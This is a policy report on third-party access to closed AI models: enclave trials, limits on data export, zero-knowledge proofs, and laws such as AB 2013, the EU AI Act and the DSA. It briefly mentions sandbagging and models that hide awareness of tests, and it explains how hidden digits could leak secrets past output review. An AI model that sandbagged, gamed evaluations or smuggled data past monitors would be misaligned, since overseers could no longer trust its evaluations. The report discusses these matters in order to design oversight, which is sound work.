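OpenMined, the subject of the case study, is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for studying data without receiving a copy. Its early work with outside researchers concerned recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online. The project grew out of the Christchurch Call, an international response to the live-streamed attacks on two New Zealand mosques in 2019. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) described a plan to audit systems at Twitter and Microsoft. By the time the project ended in November 2023, OpenMined had installed PySyft at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

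Four outside researchers queried logs of how users had interacted with the recommendations. PySyft added random noise to the answers, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could infer much about any one user. The researchers learned about private data without going to either company, but they studied records of behavior rather than the algorithms' internal calculations. The case study doesn't mention a hardware enclave.

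Later trials put language models inside enclaves.

| Trial | Model | Work inside the enclave | Internals used? | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute, 2024 | GPT-2 (public) | Test on five rows of biology data | No | 28 minutes to agree on and run one computation |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B (public) | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | No | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
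| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 (public), about 744 billion weights | Recording activations | Yes | 33% slower than outside the enclave |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's AI institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (secret), size unpublished | Secret safety prompts | No | Unpublished |

In the 2024 trial, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's closed models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that transferring the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of the 28-minute trial. The participants, all on a call together, spent the rest preparing and approving the code. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would want to hide.

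Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave that had no graphics chip. Their model produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and each token cost 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from the slower processor, since the same kind of processor cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens even without an enclave. To save memory, they had to round the weights to four bits, and the model scored 51% on MMLU, against 59% for the unrounded version on the graphics chip. They expected an enclave with a suitable graphics chip to reduce the 48-fold cost to as little as fivefold.

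Newer hardware did much better. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, in an enclave on eight graphics chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed ordinary text generation by about 7% and activation recording by 33%. A graphics chip normally replays a stored sequence of operations for each token, but the replay skips the code that copies activations. To record them, the main processor has to send the chip each operation separately, and the enclave encrypts that traffic, which adds delay.

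In a second set of timings, ordinary generation outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds and recording activations inside one took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. But recording took 1.567 seconds even without an enclave, so the recording tool, *vLLM-Lens*, caused most of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, so they have a reason to present the results favorably. Even so, a fivefold slowdown would be acceptable for many probe experiments. *vLLM-Lens* reads only the main activations that pass from layer to layer, so it supports fewer methods than NNsight.

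### The Gemini pilots

Google announced the first trials in which both sides had secrets to protect on August 27, 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an AI auditing institute, brought unused prompts about hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a collection that MLCommons maintains. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model it had released in 2025.

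PySyft coordinated the evaluation on a single H100 graphics chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or replies, so it couldn't train a later model on them.

AVERI still had to trust Google, which owned the model and the cloud and whose services signed and verified the attestation. Parts of Google's code were also closed to inspection, because rewriting them with public components would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The pilots show that a large company will load a closed model into an enclave with an outsider's secret test, but not yet that the outsider can avoid having to trust the company.

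### Limits on what leaves

An enclave protects secrets only if the results don't reveal them. One safeguard is a limit on the amount of data that leaves. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the enclave released ten megabytes of results a day, exporting the whole model would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per day = 100,000 days

or about 274 years. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would still leave 137 years. The company would need to apply the limit to all researchers together, since 100 people who each exported ten megabytes a day could finish in 1,000 days.

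The same limit allows useful research. The 8,192 activations from each of 1,000 replies, at two bytes per number, come to about 16 megabytes, or two days' allowance. If the researcher fits the probe inside the enclave, only its 8,193 learned numbers, or 16 kilobytes, have to leave.

But the limit does little to prevent imitation. If reasoning texts average 15 kilobytes each, 10,000 of them could be exported in 15 days, and the experiments on DeepSeek's R1 used about that many problems to train a student model. Secrets about a model's design are even smaller. One byte can record the number of layers in any model with up to 255 layers, and a page of text could describe an unpublished training method.

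Output review, in which a person or program checks results before release, can catch an obvious leak, such as a file of weights, but would have trouble with a hidden one. Suppose a model has 61 layers and a dishonest researcher's program reports a probe's accuracy as 0.873461. The last two digits give the number of layers, but the result looks ordinary. The company could round every score to two decimal places, but the researcher could still spread the secret across many scores. Reading the program would be a better way to find a hidden leak.

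Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem either. It hides one person's record among many, but the number of layers is a fact about the whole model. A researcher may also have a good reason to know that number, because choosing which layer to probe is part of the experiment. A company that wanted to hide these details could number the available layers arbitrarily or offer only a few, but that would make the results harder to interpret.

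### Exploratory research

Enclaves suit fixed tests best. A benchmark has a set list of questions and produces a score, so the model's owner and the researchers can approve the code once and know in advance what kind of output it will produce.

Interpretability researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they see it. Inside an enclave, each follow-up comparison, such as the one that exposed the false signal on Maple in the sandbagging contest, could require a new request. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on each computation took about 27 minutes. At that pace, 20 revisions would take about nine hours of meetings. PySyft also lets a data owner review code later, but the researcher might then wait a day to discover a small error, such as a wrong axis on a chart.

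The two sides could save time by approving a set of operations in advance instead of reviewing each program. NDIF already works this way, and the team behind the 2024 trial suggested using NNsight inside enclaves. Trask and colleagues describe a method for the Gemini work in which either side can hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. With a list of approved operations, a researcher could revise an experiment many times without showing the company each version.

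The company would then depend more on limiting what leaves the enclave, because approved operations can be harmful when combined. At ten megabytes a day, for example, someone could use edited runs to export a matrix of 59 million weights from Llama 3.1 8B in 12 days. A limit that is safe for a trillion-weight model may therefore be too loose for a small one.

Browsing is harder to accommodate because a researcher looking through 5,000 passages that activate a strange feature would create a lot of work for an output reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share directly. An AI agent inside the enclave could read the passages and export a one-paragraph summary, but the researcher would have to trust the summary, and it could still contain a secret.

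*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would expose a model's internal signals without its raw weights and control what can be exported. It considers the underlying enclave technology ready for use, but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. For now, researchers could plausibly use an enclave to check findings they first made on an open model, but it is poorly suited to looking for new ones.

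### Hardware flaws and many chips

All of this depends on the chip being secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on enclaves, including one that inferred information from patterns in encrypted memory and another that made two addresses point to the same location in memory. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could also forge an attestation and trick a company into sending its weights to an ordinary computer.

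Manufacturers can fix some flaws, and anyone checking an attestation can reject chips with outdated firmware. But ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concluded in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology can't secure an entire system on its own. It advises users to adopt the technology only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs, and to account for the risks that remain.

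The location of the machine determines who bears most of that risk. If the company hosts the enclave itself, the weights stay with the company, but its staff can tamper with the hardware that protects the researcher's prompts. An outside cloud gives the researcher more protection from the company but exposes the weights to another organization's staff. Running the same test on chips from two manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in either chip could then expose the model.

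Another difficulty is that large models don't fit on one chip. The Gemini pilots used one chip, and the GLM-5.1 trial used eight. *vLLM-Lens* reports running Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, across four machines, but without an enclave. An enclave spanning several machines would have to encrypt the traffic between them, and the 2024 team warned that even the timing of that traffic might reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves that span many machines as their next goal, so no one has yet demonstrated an enclave for the largest closed models.

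### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on a chip manufacturer. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. Bluemke and colleagues compare this kind of verification to proving that a bar customer is old enough to drink without showing the name and address on their driver's license.

For a secret model, the company would first publish a hash C of its weights W. After running a prompt x and getting a reply y, it could prove that

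some W exists for which hash(W) = C and model(W, x) = y

without revealing W. If it used the same C for every test, outsiders would know that it hadn't switched models. The company could prove a benchmark score in the same way, or that a probe's reading came from the model's real activations.

These proofs take a lot of computation because they must cover every step of the model's calculation. Llama 3.1 8B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens involves about eight trillion multiplications. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave, which was already very slow. Charnock and colleagues also think these tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. Because the company runs the model, it would normally see the researcher's prompts, so such a proof protects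 the model better than it protects the research.

### Who approves the code

In the process Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave runs code only after both sides approve it, and whoever rents the machine can switch the machine off. A company can therefore reject an experiment that might leak its weights, or one that might embarrass it, and the researcher may not be able to tell which reason applied.

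Schnabl and colleagues divide the authority differently. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, and the company supplies the model without seeing the questions. The enclave isolates the test code and releases a single combined result. The company would have to trust the regulator to reject code that hides secrets in that result, but it couldn't veto an unwelcome question. Bluemke and colleagues suggest requiring several parties, such as funders and groups representing vulnerable people, to approve the use of an especially sensitive model.

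Negotiating access already takes more effort than running the computation. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Better enclaves would weaken the argument that outside access is too dangerous, but a company could still refuse to load its model into one unless a law or a court required it to.

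## Can courts and regulators compel disclosure?

Courts and regulators can often make a company reveal a trade secret, but usually only to people who must keep it secret. Making a company tell the public is harder. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging in court a California law that requires it to publish facts about its training data. The law doesn't mention weights or activations, but the case will affect what any American state can require AI companies to reveal.

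### California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources of the data, its approximate size, whether any of it is copyrighted or personal, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. The law covers systems released since January 2022. Hattingh points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) that the law has no exception for trade secrets.

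A summary like this could help researchers judge whether a model saw a set of test questions during training, but companies have revealed little so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both complied. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material and partner data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

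xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a similarly general summary the next day. It said that fuller compliance would expose its secrets. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law during the case.

xAI's property argument begins with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The company claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. A competitor who knew these things could see what its own data lacked. Since a published secret is no longer a secret, xAI argues, the law would destroy the company's property and offer nothing in return.

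xAI calls this an outright appropriation, comparable to seizing land. As a fallback, it argues that the law is a "regulatory taking", a rule that damages property so badly that the government must pay. Courts decide that question by weighing the economic loss, the character of the government's action and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. xAI says it began developing these secrets in early 2023, a year before anyone introduced the bill.

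Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won the appropriation argument over a trade secret, and doubts that a high-level summary would reveal a trade secret. For example, a developer with a new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how.

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's description of them as "classic commercial speech", which gets less protection.

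### The ruling and the appeal

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-transparency law, criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and had not said that its own were unusual in content or size. In the Ninth Circuit, a company must identify its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but he couldn't tell from xAI's description whether its datasets qualified.

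That reasoning wouldn't help a state that ordered companies to publish their weights, because a company could identify the secret file exactly and show that publication would destroy its value. xAI had difficulty because it claimed secrecy for something much vaguer.

On free speech, Bernal found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, since later evidence might show that the law required more than consumers needed. According to Lawfare, intermediate scrutiny is itself stricter than the standard courts have traditionally applied to disclosure rules.

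The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by November 28. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings.

If the Ninth Circuit adopted strict scrutiny, other laws that make AI companies publish safety information could also be struck down, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Bernal distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government. A law giving researchers access to internals might be safer still, because a company that lets a scientist record activations isn't making a statement to anyone. Such a law would more likely face the property argument.

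### When disclosure takes property

The leading case on that argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data before it could sell a pesticide. It objected when Congress let the EPA disclose some of that data and use it to assess competitors' products.

The Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data, which depended on the law in force at the time.

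| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would disclosure take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | It made no promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | It promised to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| After September 30, 1978 | It warned that the agency could disclose safety data | No |

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data and thought publishing it would also be a taking. For data from the middle period, the Court held that Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation, but it didn't order the agency to keep the data secret. A government that takes a trade secret may therefore have to pay for it, but can sometimes still publish it. xAI stresses that California's law provides no way to compensate it.

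A later decision gave companies more protection. In 2002 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that nobody had explicitly promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the states' long history of not regulating those ingredients.

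The timing of a law therefore matters. If a state announced that every model trained from next year must be open to approved researchers, a developer would struggle to claim that it had expected otherwise. The same rule would be harder to defend for models already trained. Hattingh fears that current laws are creating the wrong expectation, because they let companies withhold trade secrets even when the public has a strong interest in knowing them.

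Requiring an AI company to give researchers access might also count as a taking, even if they copy nothing. xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California appropriated farmers' right to keep people out by letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. An AI company could make the same argument about researchers on its servers. But the Court wrote that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings, and that a government can require access as a condition of a license or similar benefit. A law that presented research access as a safety inspection would be more likely to survive a takings challenge than one that justified it by scientific curiosity.

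xAI's own motion suggests another way to make such a law safer. It complains that AB 2013 gives companies no means of marking information as confidential, and contrasts it with laws under which officials decide case by case whether the public needs to know. The EU's highest court has required a decision of that kind.

### Weighing a secret against an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating business, found the customer a poor financial risk. The customer asked how the system had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet refused to say more, partly because it considered the logic a trade secret.

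The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A company might instead explain how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much to disclose. It can still rule for the company, but a claim of secrecy isn't enough by itself. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

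The ruling offers interpretability researchers little direct help. The right to an explanation belongs to a person affected by an important automated decision, so a scientist can't use it to study a model in general. The explanation also concerns only one result, and a company may be able to produce it by changing inputs and observing outputs, without revealing the model's activations. The judge or official may see more than the affected person does, but only to decide what that person should receive.

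### What lawsuits let outsiders see

American lawsuits already give some outsiders access to AI companies' secrets. During discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence, a party can demand material that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs. Trade secrecy does not automatically exempt material, but under the federal rules a judge can issue a protective order so that the other side sees a secret only "in a specified way".

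*Tremblay v. OpenAI* shows how restrictive these arrangements can be. The novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors accused OpenAI of training its models on their books without permission. Under an order of September 24, 2024, their lawyers could inspect the training data at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a secured computer without an internet connection. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and agree to confidentiality. They couldn't bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. They could take notes on a computer OpenAI supplied and leave with a copy of the notes, but they couldn't copy training data into them.

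xAI cites this order as evidence that courts treat training data as secret. The order shows just as clearly that OpenAI had to let its opponents examine the secret. The authors' side could look at the data itself, whereas AB 2013 entitles the public only to a summary.

An interpretability researcher could inspect a company's protected material as an expert witness, though the company can object to a particular expert. The federal court in San Francisco normally lets parties use such material only for the lawsuit, so the researcher probably could not publish what they learned. Some evidence becomes public if a judge relies on it to decide the case, but the company can ask the court to seal it.

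The subject of the lawsuit also limits what anyone may inspect. An author might persuade a judge to allow tests of whether a model's weights can reproduce a novel, but the judge would have little reason to let the author's expert study how the model detects safety tests. Any inspection would also end if the parties settled.

Litigants also depend on the company to find and hand over the right material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a dispute over the magazines Meta used in training. Meta had disclosed only nine issues from a 17-year period, which the judge said "seems rather fanciful to me". A judge can order a company to search again. Someone who doubts a published summary can complain to the state but has no comparable way to examine the records.

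### What European regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act lets regulators compel disclosure without a lawsuit. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Those documents cover a model's architecture and number of weights, so the office can learn facts that OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold.

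Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm from a very capable model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

If the AI Office suspected that a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, the office could first ask for the developer's internal studies of the problem. If those were inconclusive, it could appoint an interpretability researcher, who might need to edit the model's activations. The phrase "technical means and tools" in Article 92 seems broad enough to cover this, though the article doesn't mention activations. The developer might argue that ordinary API access was enough.

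The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding access or giving misleading information. A developer is therefore less free to refuse an evaluator under Article 92 than Anthropic was when it refused Britain's institute.

The Commission's enforcement powers under these rules took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties did. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the powers had been in force for four months, too short a time to judge how readily the Commission will use them or how much access it will seek.

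A company can't refuse a valid request on the grounds of trade secrecy, but Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. An expert who examined a model's activations for the AI Office therefore couldn't freely publish them.

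Article 78 of the EU AI Act preserves the exceptions in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. An appointed expert who revealed wrongdoing might therefore have a defense, but publishing an ordinary scientific finding would be risky.

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promises about outside evaluators, and Meta declined to sign.

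Signatories must generally have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they look early for evaluators but can't find suitable ones. The evaluators must have adequate access, information and time.

Under the Code, adequate access can include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The list implies that outside evaluators may need a model's internals, but it doesn't entitle every evaluator to all of them. Appropriate access depends on the risk and the testing method, and the developer must also consider security.

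The developer first decides what is appropriate, and it could choose evaluators whose methods need only text. The AI Office could later decide that the evaluation was inadequate, but the Code doesn't let a rejected researcher appeal for access to activations. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, partly to make the wording more definite.

For models already on the market, the Code separately requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with minimal safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

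This arrangement is the best one here for scientists who publish their work. But the promise doesn't specifically mention activations or gradients, which appear only in the list of what evaluation teams may need. An academic given access under it could publish a study of a model's written reasoning but might be unable to check whether that reasoning matched the computation behind it.

### State laws and redactions

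American states have mostly required documents from companies. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

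The law doesn't let officials inspect a model. A company that never invited an outside evaluator would comply by saying so.

SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the state must also leave trade secrets out of its public reports. Sokhansanj sees these provisions as a safety valve, since a company that may withhold its secrets can hardly claim that the state has taken them. They make SB 53 easier to defend than AB 2013 and less likely to reveal anything a company wants to hide.

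Hattingh gives the example of a developer that invents a very efficient safety test. If competitors could copy the test once they knew its basic idea, the developer might lawfully redact the whole description. Readers would then know that the company had tested its model, but not whether the test was any good. A company could also redact something that only arguably qualified as a trade secret, because nobody would make it prove the claim.

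New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish safety plans, with redactions allowed for trade secrets, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In the bills that Hattingh compared in September 2025, New York's, unlike California's, let officials ask to see the unredacted plan, but it didn't specify what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction.

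Hattingh proposes that companies submit their redactions to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them, and that the public's need for information to understand a catastrophic risk override trade secrecy. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest trade secret claims and let members of the public ask it to do so. Under a similar procedure for AI, an outside researcher could argue that a company had hidden too much, but still couldn't run an experiment on the model. Hattingh acknowledges that understanding a risk may sometimes require "deep access" to databases or weights.

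### The federal testing framework

The federal government has sought access to models instead of documents. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Companies may not feel free to refuse. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Such pressure can give officials access to a model faster than a statute could, but it leaves companies and the public without settled rules.

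The administration has also declined to release details of the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the government's testers read activations or only send prompts, or whether independent scientists could join them. If testers find a fault and the company disputes it, nobody else will have the evidence to judge who is right.

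### Access for officials and access for scientists

Confidentiality makes sense when an official has to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. The AI Office can read a confidential report, order the developer to fix a fault and publish a short explanation, without needing anyone else to repeat its experiment.

Scientists need to be able to check the evidence behind a finding. If an expert appointed under Article 92 found that a model hid its awareness of tests, other researchers would want to know which activations the expert had measured, which prompts produced them and whether a simpler explanation fit. The organizers of the sandbagging contest could expose the blue team's mistakes because they knew how they had built the models and were free to publish the details. An error in a confidential evaluation might go unnoticed until a second appointed expert happened to find it.

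Lawmakers could narrow this gap without making weights public. They could require regulators to publish the methods and results of an evaluation after removing genuine secrets, or let a second team repeat an important experiment under the same safeguards. Article 78 doesn't obviously forbid either measure. But a scientist would still have to wait for an official to open an investigation and choose the question. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms by letting researchers apply for non-public data to answer their own questions.

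## Does the Digital Services Act open models to researchers?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers the right to apply for non-public data. Of the laws described so far, it comes closest to giving them a right of access. Its drafters were thinking mostly of social media, so it suits requests for click counts and moderation records better than requests for anything inside a language model. Since August 2026, however, the Act's strictest rules have also covered ChatGPT.

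Those rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates them as very large platforms or search engines. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the total at 28. Their providers must assess the "systemic risks" the services create in the EU. In the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union, these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and mental well-being.

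### Who can ask for what

Article 40, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, treats officials and two groups of researchers differently.

| Who asks | What they can get | Purpose | Where the request goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission or a national authority | Data needed to check compliance, and an explanation of how the provider's algorithms work and how it tested them | Enforcing the Act | To the provider |
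| Vetted researchers | Non-public data | Studying systemic risks in the EU, or the measures against them | To a national authority, which makes the demand |
| Researchers who meet fewer conditions | Data that is publicly accessible on the service | Studying systemic risks in the EU | To the provider |

A vetted researcher is someone a national authority has approved for one project. Applicants must belong to a research organization, which can be a civil society group if it does scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. People who want only public data don't need that affiliation, but they must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request no more than they need.

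The rule on public data partly protects qualifying researchers, because a company shouldn't stop them from collecting what anyone can see. It is unclear how much the rule covers on ChatGPT, where a reply doesn't exist until someone asks for it. If replies count as publicly accessible, OpenAI could have trouble enforcing its ban on extracting output "programmatically" against these researchers, but they would still get only text.

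### One application, step by step

Suppose a political scientist at a Dutch university suspects that, before elections, a search engine's AI summaries cite some parties' websites far more than others. The company that runs the search engine has its European base in Ireland. The scientist wants records of the sources the summaries cited and the results of tests the company ran before launching the feature.

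The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a set of detailed rules known as a delegated act, establishes the procedure. It has been in force since October 29, 2025. The company must publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, but they may also ask for data it doesn't list. Each country has an authority called its Digital Services Coordinator. The scientist applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch coordinator or directly to the Irish one, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The Dutch coordinator can give an opinion, but the Irish one decides because the company is based in Ireland.

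In the application, the scientist must prove their affiliation and independence, disclose the funding, describe the data and explain why the project needs it. They must also identify privacy and security risks, explain how the university will control them, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

The Irish regulator has 80 working days to either send the company a "reasoned request", which is a formal demand for the data, or explain why it can't. It can take longer if it gives reasons for the delay. The request sets when access begins and ends, and how the company must provide it. The regulator publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

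The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". Either way, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be sufficient for the research. For instance, it might object to sending the raw test results but offer to let the scientist analyze them on the company's computers.

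The regulator has another 15 days to decide. If the company claims a vulnerability, the regulator considers whether the company has substantiated it, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the chosen method of access already reduces the risk. Under the rules, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter security. Companies are in a stronger position under California's SB 53, which lets them redact a trade secret without offering anything in its place.

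A company that objects to the decision has five working days to request mediation and must pay for it. The regulator doesn't have to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and start, and up to 40 more to reach a settlement. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands, though the company can go to court at any point. Without a court case or an extension, the stages could take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, by which time the company might have replaced the model that wrote the summaries.

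The regulator also chooses the method of access. The company might send the data to the university, or the scientist might have to work in a secure environment run by the company or a third party. The operator of a secure environment must record who uses it, limit copying and supply enough computing power for the project. The company can't forbid standard analytical tools if that would hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes that restriction. This rule would matter to interpretability researchers, who depend on specialized software.

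### The first year

Researchers got these rights late. They had expected to be able to request non-public data starting on February 17, 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, submitted a request that day about chatbots and the European elections, then waited 20 months for the delegated act.

When the new rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch applied again, this time about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google. The group fears that publishers will lose the traffic that pays for reliable reporting. Its searches in September 2025 had produced several summaries that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he left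 office.

AlgorithmWatch sent the request to the German coordinator. A year later, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) described the group as already using vetted access for this investigation, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only an application. Even if the application succeeds, the group will learn how people use the summaries but nothing about how the model writes them.

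Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi have described in detail how their team's request for data was rejected. The team, made up of two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and internal guidelines for moderators. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on February 19, 2026.

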